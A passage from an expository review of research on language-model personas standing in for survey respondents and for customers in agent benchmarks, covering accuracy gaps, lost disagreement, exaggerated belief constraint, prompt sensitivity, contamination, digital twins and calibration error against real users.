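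The best of the OpenAI models tested, GPT-4o-mini, missed the overall percentages by an average of 4 points, and the worst missed by 23. GPT-4o-mini put approval of Donald Trump at 39%, close to the real 42%. But 85% of its Black personas disapproved of him, compared with 70% of Black respondents. If about 180 of the 1,500 respondents were Black, roughly their share of the population, the survey's margin of error for them would be about 7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The average error for subgroups was 8 points. About a fifth of the people who disapproved of Trump approved of him in the simulation, and about a fifth of his approvers disapproved, so these errors partly cancel in the total.

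Verasight's fourth report, *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Morris and Leff, 2026), covered more topics and used a newer model, GPT-5.2. Pollsters and market researchers submitted questions, which 2,000 adults and their matching personas answered. The average error across 52 single-answer questions was 14.5 points, with 12.1 points for politics and 23.4 for health care. The error was only 2.5 points on whether restricting Black Lives Matter protests is acceptable, but 33 points on whether employers respect online degrees. Party is a good guide to people's answers on the first question but not on the second.

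The personas did so poorly on questions that allowed several answers that Morris and Leff left those questions out of the averages. The personas never chose 24 of the 77 options, including one that 40% of respondents had picked. The prompt may have contributed to the errors, because it told the model to think hard about how each of the persona's traits should affect its response, which is close to telling it to stereotype.

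*Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) found similar problems when it compared 18 models with a large survey of Americans' views on policy. The models relied heavily on party and were much less accurate for uncommon groups, such as Black Republicans. A common reason for using synthetic respondents is that some groups are hard to reach.

### Too little disagreement

In the dam example, conservatives no longer disagree with one another at all. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, found a milder loss of disagreement in GPT-3.5. They created 30 personas for each of 7,530 ANES respondents and had the personas rate their feelings towards 11 groups, such as Muslims, liberals and the Republican Party, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

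Every average rating from the personas fell within one standard deviation of the human average. This is a loose standard because a standard deviation on these scales can exceed 20 points, but the average ratings also put the groups in nearly the right order. However, the personas' ratings varied much less than people's, and partisan personas' ratings of the parties and ideological groups were often 10 to 20 points too extreme.

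Too little variation makes a small study look adequate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change *d* in an average, at the usual level of significance, a researcher needs about

*n* = 7.84 × (*s* / *d*)²

respondents, where *s* is the standard deviation. Bisbee and colleagues applied this kind of calculation to the gap between partisans' feelings about their own party and the other one. In the human data, the gap had grown by 7.8 points since 2012, with a standard deviation of 31.4, so *n* is about 127. In the generated data, the growth was 12.5 points and the standard deviation 16.1, so *n* is about 13. With an adjustment for small samples, the figures are 129 and 16. A researcher who trusted the personas and recruited 16 real people would have only about a 15% chance of detecting the real change.

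The personas also gave a misleading picture of how ratings vary with characteristics such as age and income. Bisbee and colleagues used regression to estimate how strongly each characteristic is associated with a rating when the others are held constant. Of these estimates, 48% differed significantly between the human and generated data. In about a third of those cases the sign was reversed, so a characteristic associated with warmer feelings among people was associated with colder feelings among personas.

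Generating more personas narrows the margin of error around the model's average but doesn't correct that average if it is wrong. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) used Bisbee and colleagues' data to calculate intervals that should have contained the real average 85% of the time but did so 3% of the time. Correcting the intervals requires some answers from real people.

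Models newer than GPT-3.5 have related faults. Xiao and colleagues gave a personality questionnaire to eight models, mostly from 2025 and 2026, and seven gave less varied answers than people did. People's answers were as varied as if they had used 3.69 of the five options equally often. The figure was 3.23 for Qwen3-32B and 1.36 for one model trained for role-play, which answered "3" to 83.7% of the questions.

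### Beliefs that fit together too neatly

Political scientists use the word "constraint" for how well one of a person's opinions predicts the others. Suppose 100 people and 100 personas answer two questions: should taxes on the rich be raised, and should buying a gun require a permit?

| Answers | People | Personas |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 30 | 45 |
| Yes to taxes only | 20 | 5 |
| Yes to permits only | 20 | 5 |
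| No to both | 30 | 45 |

The tax and permit proposals each have 50% support among both people and personas, so comparing the totals would reveal no problem. But someone who knows a person's view on taxes can correctly guess their view on permits 60% of the time, compared with 90% for a persona. The correlation between the two answers is 0.2 for people and 0.8 for personas.

With dozens of questions, researchers summarise these correlations by looking for the single scale that captures as much of the variation in the answers as possible. This scale is called the first principal component. In American politics it usually runs roughly from left to right. For two questions with a positive correlation *r*, and with both answers given equal weight, its share of the variance is

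(1 + *r*) / 2

This share is 60% for the people in the example and 90% for the personas. It would be 50% if the answers were unrelated and 100% if they always agreed. With 52 unrelated questions, it would be only about 2%, so a large share means that many different opinions vary mostly along one scale.

Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared constraint in personas from 28 models with constraint in people, using 52 attitude questions from the 2024 General Social Survey. Constraint was substantially higher among the personas. Much of the excess came from demographics, since comparing only personas with the same traits reduced constraint far more than doing the same for people. The models also put too much weight on the main scale and lacked some of the weaker patterns alongside it. A weaker pattern might be a group of voters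 who favour both high taxes and strict limits on immigration.

This matters to anyone who uses a synthetic population to find such voters. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) recommends counting it as a failure when relationships in synthetic data are cleaner than those in human data. This failure is easy to overlook because clean results look like good data.

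### Personas against a lookup table

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested whether personas predict individuals' answers better than a table of the most common answers among real people with similar demographics. The study used 10 questions from the General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, with data from 63 countries for the latter. Two Claude models and two Llama models answered as the respondents.

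On the American questions, the table predicted 58.9% of individual answers correctly. The best language model matched that, and a standard statistical model reached 62.2%. On the international questions, the table predicted 38.8% correctly, and the language models between 17% and 28%.

The table has an advantage because it is built from real answers to the same question. A company with a new question has no such table, so personas could still be useful to it. But the result suggests that where survey data already exist, personas built from demographics add nothing to predictions about individuals.

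Chen and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in answers a person's group explains. In the dam example, ideology explains 4% of the variation among real people and 100% among the personas. The distortions they measured were sometimes nearly as large. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the models' answers. For attitudes to gender roles, the figures were about 10% for people and 60% to 69% for the models.

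Asking for the probability of each possible answer, instead of a single answer, brought the overall percentages much closer to the real ones. The models still exaggerated the role of demographics, so picking the likeliest answer isn't the only cause. Of the two Claude models, the more capable Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated it more than the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The models also put differences between groups in the wrong places, so a researcher can't correct the exaggeration by shrinking every difference by the same amount. Chen and colleagues looked for the group with the most extreme view on each question, and Sonnet 4.6's answers had the wrong group as the most extreme in half of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones. In one case, real people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points on whether the government should provide for everyone, while the personas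 differed by 74. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that the groups that disagree most in reality are often not the ones that disagree most in a simulation. For GPT-4o's ratings of how likeable websites are, the correlation between real and simulated disagreement was −0.37.

### The same persona in a different order

Chen and colleagues next changed details of the prompt that should not affect the answers. Reversing the order of the answer options changed about 10% of the two Claude models' answers to the American questions. Rewriting the list of demographics as a sentence changed about 9%, while running an identical prompt twice changed only 1% to 3%. On the international questions, reversing the options changed 14% of Sonnet's answers and 23% of Haiku's.

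Shor and colleagues found that changing only the order of the facts in each profile moved overall support for some policies by 10 points or more. Real respondents are also sensitive to the wording and order of questions, but they aren't read a list of their own attributes before a survey.

There may be no neutral way to word a persona's profile. When Bisbee and colleagues replaced "You are" with "I am" in their profiles, the personas became less polarised but less accurate overall. They also found that the same prompt produced similar answers in April and June 2023 but noticeably different ones in July, after OpenAI had updated the model.

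With so many possible set-ups, a researcher could keep trying until one produces the expected result. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) found that the choice of set-up can dramatically change estimates of even simple effects. It concluded that success with one set-up and one topic can't be assumed to carry over to others.

### Faithful personas, polarised populations

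Xiao and colleagues found that, for personality, the better each persona follows its profile, the less the population as a whole resembles a real one. They assigned each persona a low, neutral or high level of each trait, such as extraversion, and then gave it a questionnaire. They measured adherence by the rank correlation between assigned level and score, which is high if "high" personas score above "neutral" ones and "neutral" ones above "low" ones, regardless of how far apart the scores are.

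Groups of real people overlap. Suppose the "high" group averages 3.5 on a five-point scale and the "low" group 2.5, with a standard deviation of 0.8 in each. This is a very large difference by the standards of personality research, yet if one person is drawn from each group, the one from the "low" group will score higher about 19% of the time. Each such case lowers the rank correlation. A model can avoid these cases by giving all the "high" personas about 4.8 and all the "low" ones about 1.2. Every persona then follows its profile, but the population is made up of people with extreme scores, with too few in between.

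A model can therefore have excellent adherence but poor population fidelity. Qwen3-32B had the widest gap between the two groups, 13.7 standard deviations, and a rank correlation of 0.94.

Weaker adherence to personas does not necessarily make a simulated population more realistic. MiniMax's role-playing model had a rank correlation of 0.41 and a gap of only 1.1 standard deviations, but its simulated population was the furthest from the human one. The exaggeration also depends on the task. When the same personas judged moral dilemmas, their political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's answers. Most of the models in this study were open models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and none was a general-purpose GPT, Claude or Gemini model.

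### Did the models already know the answers?

A model may reproduce a survey's results because they were in its training data, a problem called contamination. The General Social Survey and the American National Election Studies are public, and many articles discuss their findings. Contamination would make a model seem more accurate on old questions than it will be on new ones.

Asking a model whether it recalls a survey's results isn't a reliable test of whether it retains them. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), three models were each asked ten times per question for the published results of the 2022 General Social Survey, and every time they said that they didn't recall them. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) reports the same response in all 180 attempts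 with other survey questions. But when the researchers made two of the models give figures from memory, accuracy improved by 0.54 and 1.57 points. The models may therefore retain something of the results, even if they can't reproduce a table of them.

Contamination can affect personality tests too. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found stronger signs of it for the Big Five Inventory, which Xiao and colleagues used, than for two less widely cited questionnaires. A model trained on the inventory may also have learned which answers count as extraverted, which would make extreme scores easier to produce.

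A better test uses polls conducted after the model was trained, because their results can't be in its training text. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) took 250 questions from such polls, conducted in October and early November 2026. Morris tested GPT-4o-mini with a question about a proposal to limit cities' power to restrict new housing, a debate that arose after the model's training text ended.

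| Answer | People | Personas |
|---|---|---|
| Limit local zoning rules | 28% | 59% |
| Keep them unchanged | 43% | 41% |
| Don't know | 29% | 0% |

The personas reversed the result. Even excluding those who answered "don't know", 39% of real respondents supported the change, far below the personas' 59%. The prompt may partly explain why the personas' "don't know" answers are missing, since an answer that 29% of people give will rarely be the most likely one for any one persona. One question isn't enough to establish how often such reversals happen, but Verasight's fourth report also used a new survey, and its average error was much larger than GPT-4o-mini's 4 points on familiar questions. The two reports used different models and topics, so contamination may not explain the larger error.

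Other results show that models can do more than recall. GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, yet with the help of party labels, its personas matched most respondents' votes in 2020. GPT-4 predicted the results of experiments, including unpublished ones. A model can evidently apply a familiar political divide to a new question. Party labels provided much less information about opinion on zoning, which follows party lines less closely.

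## Does a more detailed persona behave more like a real person?

Adding real information about a person to a persona, beyond basics such as age, sex and party, improves predictions of that person's answers, but mostly on subjects the information covers. The largest study found only a small gain. Details that a model invents can make a population of personas more varied, but they provide no information about any particular person and sometimes add bias.

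### Two hundred attributes per persona

*DeepPersona* argues for invented detail. The researchers had GPT-4.1-mini extract personal attributes from about 62,000 exchanges between users and chatbots and arrange them in a tree with 8,496 entries. One branch runs from lifestyle to food preference to vegan. For each persona, a program draws basic facts such as age, gender, occupation and location from tables. The model then infers the person's values, makes up one to three life stories and derives hobbies from the stories. The program keeps adding attributes from the tree, some closely related to the core facts and some remote, until the persona has about 200.

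The personas answered six questions from the World Values Survey for six countries, with 100 simulated answers per country. The paper reports a gap to real answers 31.7% smaller than that of "cultural prompting", which specifies little more than a nationality. A prompt that hardly varies will tend to produce the same answer 100 times, so almost any varied set of personas should do better. Compared with OpenCharacter, a stronger earlier method whose personas have fewer attributes, the average Wasserstein distance to the real answers was only about 13% smaller, and for Australia it was slightly larger. The researchers didn't test the same personas with only their basic facts, so the contribution of the other attributes is unknown.

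On a personality test, the personas' average scores were 17% closer to real people's than those from cultural prompting, but OpenCharacter's were closer still in all three countries tested. For two of the three methods, the published figures for Argentina and India are identical to three decimal places, which suggests an error.

Adding detail to a persona did not always improve personalised advice, even though detail should be most useful there. Most quality ratings peaked at 200 to 250 attributes and fell at 300.

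### A scaling law with four points

*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* claims that simulated personalities approach human norms as profiles become more detailed and realistic. It compares four conditions, each with 600 personas played by one DeepSeek model, and measures how far the average personality scores at each age are from those of real people. The paper does not include what AI researchers normally call a scaling law, which is a formula, fitted to data, that predicts performance from a quantity such as model size.

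| Condition | Distance from human scores |
|---|---|
| Standard profiles written by the model | 70.25 |
| The same profiles, with an instruction to answer honestly | 63.45 |
| Profiles written like a novel, at least 2,000 words long | 51.21 |
| Fictional characters by human authors, taken from Wikidata | 23.75 |

The first improvement didn't come from added detail, because the profiles didn't change. The last may not have either. Wikidata mostly holds short factual entries, so these profiles could well be less detailed than the 2,000-word stories. The model may also have had information about the characters from its training text. The standard personas were too agreeable, too conscientious and not anxious enough, so the later conditions may have worked mainly by making them less idealised.

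Another experiment in the paper isolates the effect of detail better. The researchers gave five full profiles and shortened versions of them the same personality test, running it 300 times on each version. The full profiles produced more consistent scores in all five cases, and they made the two most similar personas much easier to tell apart. Detail therefore seems to make a persona more consistent, but a persona can give the same answers every time and still be unrealistic.

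### Two-hour interviews with 1,052 people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*, used real detail. An AI interviewer spoke to each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours about their lives and their views on society. The transcript then served as the persona. Participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey twice, two weeks apart, and the researchers calculated

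normalised accuracy = share of answers the agent matched / share of answers the person repeated

The interview agents matched 65.67% of the participants' answers, and the participants repeated 79.53% of their own answers two weeks later. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a score of 0.83. A score of 1 would mean that an agent predicts people's answers as well as their own answers from two weeks earlier do, so a score of 0.83 does not mean that the agent answered 83% of the questions correctly.

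The original version of the paper reported 0.85. The latest one, from April 2026, excludes 27 survey questions that nearly repeated interview questions and gives these results:

| Information in the persona | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 0.71 |
| Age, gender, race and political ideology | 0.74 |
| Survey answers | 0.82 |
| Interview | 0.83 |
| Interview and survey answers | 0.86 |

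Agents built from interviews beat those built from demographics by about 7 percentage points of raw accuracy, or 11 more correct answers out of 150. Much of that lead doesn't require a two-hour interview, since the agents still scored 0.79 with 80% of the transcript removed. Agents given bullet-point summaries scored 0.84, so the facts seem to matter more than the person's way of speaking.

Some of the interview agents' lead comes from looking up answers already given in the interview. A participant who tells the interviewer that a disability prevents them from working has already answered a question about employment. When Park and colleagues dropped the 100 questions most likely to have a direct answer in the interview, the interview agents' score fell to 0.80, while the scores of the demographic agents and those based on a paragraph rose to between 0.73 and 0.75.

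The evidence is also stronger for attitudes than for behaviour. In economic games played for real money, average error did not differ significantly between the kinds of agent.

### Digital twins on new questions

A digital twin is a model of a specific person, usually based on a large amount of data about them. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies with 1,784 people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article. The researchers then asked GPT-4.1 the questions from the new studies, giving it different amounts of information about each person.

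Accuracy in this table is 1 minus the average gap between the model's answer and the person's, as a share of the answer scale.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| No persona | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full record, over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full record improved accuracy by only 0.002 over demographics, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.37). It did more to improve the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers. The researchers calculated this correlation separately for each outcome, so it shows whether people who gave higher answers also had twins who did.

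Predictions can get better at ranking people without getting closer to their actual answers. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. The model might predict 3 for both from demographics alone, and 3 and 5 from their full records. Every prediction is one point off, but only the second pair puts the two people in the right order.

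Even the best correlation in the table, 0.197, is weak, accounting for about 4% of the variation (0.197 squared). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better overall than GPT-4.1.

### Can a twin beat the average answer?

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reanalysed these results and three other datasets by splitting every answer into four parts:

answer = average answer to the question + the person's general tendency + the person's lasting view on this question + noise

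Suppose people rate jazz 60 out of 100 on average, and Maria rates it 85. She rates most things 5 points higher than other people do, so 5 of her 25 extra points come from that habit. Another 15 might come from a lasting love of jazz, and the last 5 from a good mood that day.

Predicting 60 for everybody uses no information about Maria or any other individual. Yet in all four datasets, predicting the average answer was more accurate than the language model, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on a 100-point scale. Like the lookup table of common answers, this method works only for questions that people have already answered. But it shows that high accuracy doesn't prove a model can tell people apart.

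An earlier study had judged the same kind of twin a success because its accuracy was close to people's own consistency. Ahn and colleagues recalculated that score and found that the twins reached 89.0% of people's consistency, while giving the average answer reached 92.6%, so a high score doesn't show that a twin captures the individual. The interview agents' normalised accuracy of 0.83 has the same weakness, and their lead over agents built from demographics is better evidence.

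In one dataset, participants answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, so noise could be separated from lasting differences. Noise accounted for 38.8% of the variation around the average answers, general tendencies for 6.4%, and lasting views on particular questions for 54.8%. The digital twins recovered about a tenth of the variation due to these lasting views. People's own earlier answers to the same questions, which the twins didn't receive, recovered 58% of it, so people's unpredictability doesn't explain why the twins recovered so little.

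The twins did much better on questions about support for policies than on other questions. The lasting views they recovered made up 13.4% of the variation around the average answers on the ten policy questions, compared with 0.4% on the 29 other questions. The records may contain little information relevant to those other questions, but the model also seems to miss some of the relevant information they do contain. A standard statistical model trained on the same records explained 15.35% of the variation around the averages, compared with 5.28% for the twins, though the statistical model had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to each question.

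### Does it matter whether the detail is real?

For predicting an individual, it matters a great deal. If a model invents a man's hobby from his age and job, the hobby can't contain anything about him that his age and job didn't. For his real answer to a question,

P(answer | demographics, invented detail) = P(answer | demographics)

The invented hobby can still change the simulated answer, but only by adding error or by drawing out something the model could have inferred without it. Real detail can also add information the model couldn't have inferred, which fits the gains from interviews and the twins' better correlations.

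The source of the detail explains less when personas represent a whole population. Model-written detail made Li and colleagues' simulated elections less accurate, but *DeepPersona* came closer to real survey answers with detail that was also largely invented. The starting points may explain the difference. Li and colleagues began with a varied sample based on the census, so the invented life stories mainly added a bias. *DeepPersona* improved on a prompt that gave little more than a nationality, so added variety alone would help.

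Details from real people don't always help either. Personas based on the paragraphs that people wrote about themselves did worse than those based on four demographic facts, perhaps because few people mention their politics in a short self-portrait. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia and Sharma (2026) built personas from the background and earlier answers of members of LISS, a Dutch survey panel, and compared them with the same people's later answers. The personas matched the overall distribution of answers better, especially on stable attributes and values, but they still predicted individuals' answers poorly and failed to reproduce how people's opinions relate to one another.

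Much of the disagreement therefore comes from differences in what the details describe and how researchers score the results. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would give a model real and invented details of equal length about the same people.

### The same person in different situations

Harry and Feng argue that a persona that stays the same in every situation cannot capture one part of behaviour. They divide behaviour into a person's stable traits, the situation, and the person's own response to the situation. For example, someone may be formal with colleagues and joke with friends, because each setting brings out a different identity.

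To isolate the third part, they calculate

*R* = behaviour − person's average − situation's average + overall average

Suppose Ana's formality is 8 out of 10 at work and 4 at dinner, while Ben's is 6 in both places. Each person's average is 6, the average at work is 7, and the overall average is 6. At work, Ana's *R* is 8 − 6 − 7 + 6 = 1 and Ben's is −1. Some of Ana's extra point of formality may be typical of people like her, such as ambitious people. The rest, written Δ, is specific to her.

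The proof concerns only Δ. It makes two main assumptions:

- The persona contains no information about Δ beyond what the person's type and demographics reveal.
- The situations in which the person appears contain no such information either.

The argument then has four steps:

1. A fixed persona's simulated behaviour depends only on the persona, the situation and random noise.
2. Among people of the same type and demographics, the assumptions mean that none of these contains information about Δ. (This step also requires that whoever wrote the persona did so without reference to the situations.)
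3. Nothing calculated from them can contain such information. A larger model changes the calculation but not what goes into it.
4. Since Δ averages zero among people of the same type, its covariance with the simulated *R* is exactly zero.

The logic is sound, but the conclusion depends mostly on the first assumption. If a persona contains nothing about how Ana differs from people like her, no model can recover the difference. The conclusion that richer personas can't help therefore applies only when the added detail also leaves out how she differs.

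Harry and Feng acknowledge that the assumption fails if the persona includes Ana's own behaviour across situations, such as her emails to colleagues and her messages to friends. They also consider it weaker for interview transcripts, since Ana might describe how she changes at work. In a close parallel, people's earlier answers recovered 58% of their lasting views on the same questions. The second assumption can fail when people choose their own situations, as they do on Reddit.

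For small violations, Harry and Feng show that the covariance is at most

4*M*² · √((ε₁ + ε₂)/2)

where *M* is the largest possible size of *R* and Δ, and ε₁ and ε₂ measure how much information about Δ the persona and the situation contain. This limit is loose. A covariance can't exceed *M*² in any case, and the formula already allows that much when ε₁ + ε₂ reaches 0.125. That is less than a fifth of the information in the answer to a fair yes-or-no question, so a modest leak is enough to make the limit useless.

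### A test on 1,667 Reddit users

As an alternative, Harry and Feng propose storing several identities for each person. A separate step picks the identity that suits the situation, and the model acts it out. They tested this on 1,667 Reddit users, each with three posts in different forums, with Claude Haiku 4.5 simulating all of them. The last column shows how well the simulation tracked Δ.

| Source of behaviour | Share of variation between people | Correlation with Δ |
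|---|---|---|
| Real users | 1.3% | – |
| Fixed personas | 90.9% | 0.026 |
| Fixed personas, forum named | 79.9% | 0.025 |
| Several identities | 28.5% | 0.004 |

The fixed personas behaved almost the same in every forum, while nearly all the variation among real users was from one post to the next. But software scored the words of the real posts for personality, whereas the model gave ratings. A score from a single post is noisy, and noise makes stable differences between people look smaller, so the difference in measurement probably explains part of the gap.

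The new design came closer to the real figure, but its average of 28.5% overstates the improvement. That average includes an estimate of −24.8% for neuroticism, although a true share can't be negative. The other four traits average about 42%.

All three correlations with Δ are close to zero. The proof predicts this for the fixed personas, but the test couldn't reliably detect a correlation below about 0.04, and noise in the posts would keep even a perfect simulation's correlation well below 1. The result therefore neither confirms that fixed personas miss this part of behaviour nor shows that the new design captures it.

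### One added sentence

The second test used a published survey in which 829 Black American adults each rated one of four advertisements for a clinical trial. They rated its appeal, their willingness to take part and their willingness to recommend the trial. One advertisement was about managing blood pressure and another was about contributing to science. Relative to the science advertisement, the blood pressure advertisement did worse among people who trusted the healthcare system, and among people who distrusted it, than among people in between. This was true for all three ratings, giving six negative differences.

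Harry and Feng simulated the survey with 6,632 personas. Fixed personas with a stated level of trust reproduced the direction of five of the six differences. When the researchers added one sentence naming the advertisement's theme, the personas reproduced none of the six. The design with several identities reproduced two, fewer than the three expected from guessing.

The drop from five to zero overstates the change because the six differences aren't independent. All of them use the same reference group, personas with neutral trust who saw the science advertisement. The added sentence raised this group's average appeal rating from 3.09 to 3.49, which pushed the differences upwards. When the researchers instead compared the blood-pressure advertisement with the other three combined, the original fixed personas matched only two or three directions. The personas' initial success depended on the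 choice of comparison as well as the wording of the prompt.

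## Do simulated users predict how an AI system performs with real ones?

Simulated users only roughly predict how an AI system will perform with real ones. In customer service, most simulated users make an AI agent look more successful than it is with real people. The size of the error depends on which model simulates the customer and which people it represents. Simulated users are more useful for comparing versions of a system and for finding possible faults that a developer can then check.

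### A customer, an agent and a database

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard set-up, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The agent has a rulebook but can't see the instructions given to the simulated customer, so it has to find out what the customer wants.

In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or only the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The instruction also describes her as in debt, sad and very brief.

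After the conversation, a program checks that the database matches the only correct result, in which the agent has registered the return of the bottle and changed nothing else, and that the agent's messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The agent passes only if both checks succeed. An agent that returns the bottle without asking for confirmation breaks the shop's rules but can still pass, because it leaves the database in the correct state.

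Because a simulated customer can make the same request many times, Yao and colleagues could also measure reliability. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts at a task, the chance that *k* attempts picked at random all succeed is

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. An agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts has a success rate of 75%, but two attempts picked at random both succeed only 15/28 = 54% of the time.

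Later benchmarks such as τ²-bench and *T1-Bench* (2026) also pair a simulated customer with an agent that has tools. In τ²-bench, as *MUA-RL* (2025) describes it, the customer can use tools too, for example during a technical support call.

### Calibration error

To test whether simulated users are a good substitute for people, researchers give both the same tasks and compare how often the agent succeeds. Calibration error is the average gap between the two success rates, calculated separately for each level of difficulty:

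error = Σ *w*ᵢ · |*h*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ|

Here *h*ᵢ is the agent's success rate with people on tasks of difficulty *i*, *s*ᵢ is its success rate with simulated users, and *w*ᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level.

Suppose half the conversations concern easy tasks and half hard ones. The agent succeeds on easy tasks with 90% of simulated users and 70% of real users, and on hard tasks with 20% of simulated users and 40% of real users. The error is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 percentage points. Yet the overall success rate is 55% for both groups, so comparing only the overall rates would make the simulation look perfect.

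### The same agent with different customers

The nine-point spread that Seshadri and colleagues found on τ-bench came from changing only the simulator. The agent, GPT-4o, succeeded on 67.0% of the 115 retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A company that switched simulators between two tests could mistake this difference for an improvement in its agent. The success rate may have been higher with Sonnet 4.5 because that model is more capable, or because it learned the tasks in training, since they were already public.

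For the comparison with people, the researchers chose 18 of the tasks at six levels of difficulty, ranging from tasks the agent had failed in all five simulated attempts to tasks it had completed in all five. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each played the customer in four tasks. The American participants were either white speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English.

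| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

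With simulated users, the agent's success rate on these tasks was 50%. This was almost the same as its rate with real speakers of Standard American English, but about 11 points higher than its rate with real speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap between the two groups remained after the researchers controlled for age, education and experience with AI. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, though only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English were in that age group. The researchers couldn't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the Black and white participants. The differences between countries could be due to chance.

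The simulation underestimated the agent's success on the hardest tasks, which had a simulated success rate of 0% but a 30.8% success rate with American participants. It overestimated success on tasks with a simulated rate of 60%, where the rate with Americans was 39.0%. This is partly because of how the researchers sorted the tasks. An agent that succeeds on a task 20% of the time will still fail five attempts in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). The agent therefore probably failed some of the 0% tasks by chance, and a second round with the same simulator would have found some successes too. This inflates the calibration errors, but it can't easily explain the gap between dialects, because the researchers compared both groups with the same simulated results.

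Conversations with people also failed for different reasons than those with simulated users. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failures from each group. They blamed the agent for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users but only 24.5% of those with people. In 62.2% of the human cases, they blamed the user, who had often misunderstood something or followed the instructions only in part. A developer who relied on simulation might therefore work on the agent's execution and neglect customers who leave things out. Some of these human errors may come from the role-play, however, because a participant told to buy a red suitcase is more likely to forget that detail than a customer who actually wants one.

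Giving the simulated customers an identity didn't reliably reduce calibration error. Indian names and a home in Mumbai lowered the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but Kenyan names and a home in Nairobi raised the error for Kenyan participants by 8.6 points.

### Easy mode

Zhou, Sun and colleagues ran a larger comparison using a newer agent, GPT-5.2. They had 451 people in the United States play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks, with three conversations per task, and compared the people with 31 simulators.

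They summarise the likeness between simulated and real users in a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100. It is the average of six scores. Four concern behaviour: how users write, how they give information, how they ask for clarification and how they react to errors. The fifth compares users' ratings of the agent, and the sixth is 100 minus the calibration error. Each behaviour score averages several measures of the form

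similarity = 100 × 2 · min(*m*, *h*) / (*m* + *h*)

where *m* is the simulator's figure and *h* is people's. For example, GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, so the similarity is 100 × 30.6 / 64.3 = 48.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. DeepSeek came close to people in its reactions to errors but not in writing style, where it scored 45.1 and people scored 87.4.

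The agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people and did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. Zhou, Sun and colleagues call this "easy mode". Simulated customers volunteer what the agent needs and stay cooperative when it makes mistakes. In one task, the agent asked for a name and postcode, and a person typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, in the same role, answered in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. The task took three turns with GPT-4o and eight with the person. In another task, when the agent opened the wrong booking, the person said so bluntly and repeated it. GPT-4o apologised and approved extra bags for the wrong booking.

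The agent did worse with the four models trained specifically to imitate users or human style than it did with people. The researchers attribute this to the models' difficulty following complex instructions, not to greater realism. Some simulators predicted success fairly well even though they didn't write like customers. GPT-4o's calibration error was 9.6 points, not much more than the 8.1 points between groups of people.

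People often disagreed with the automatic check. They judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. People can't see the database and may miss an agent's mistake, so their judgement isn't always better. But a τ-bench score doesn't measure customer satisfaction. Having a model rate the agents doesn't solve this, since GPT-5.1 rated them as much more human-like than people did.

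The researchers also tried to correct the known faults with a persona that told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. Its use of polite language fell from 44% to 28% of messages, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks. But it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did, and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The test covered only 50 tasks and one model, so a better prompt may exist.

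### Ten planted faults

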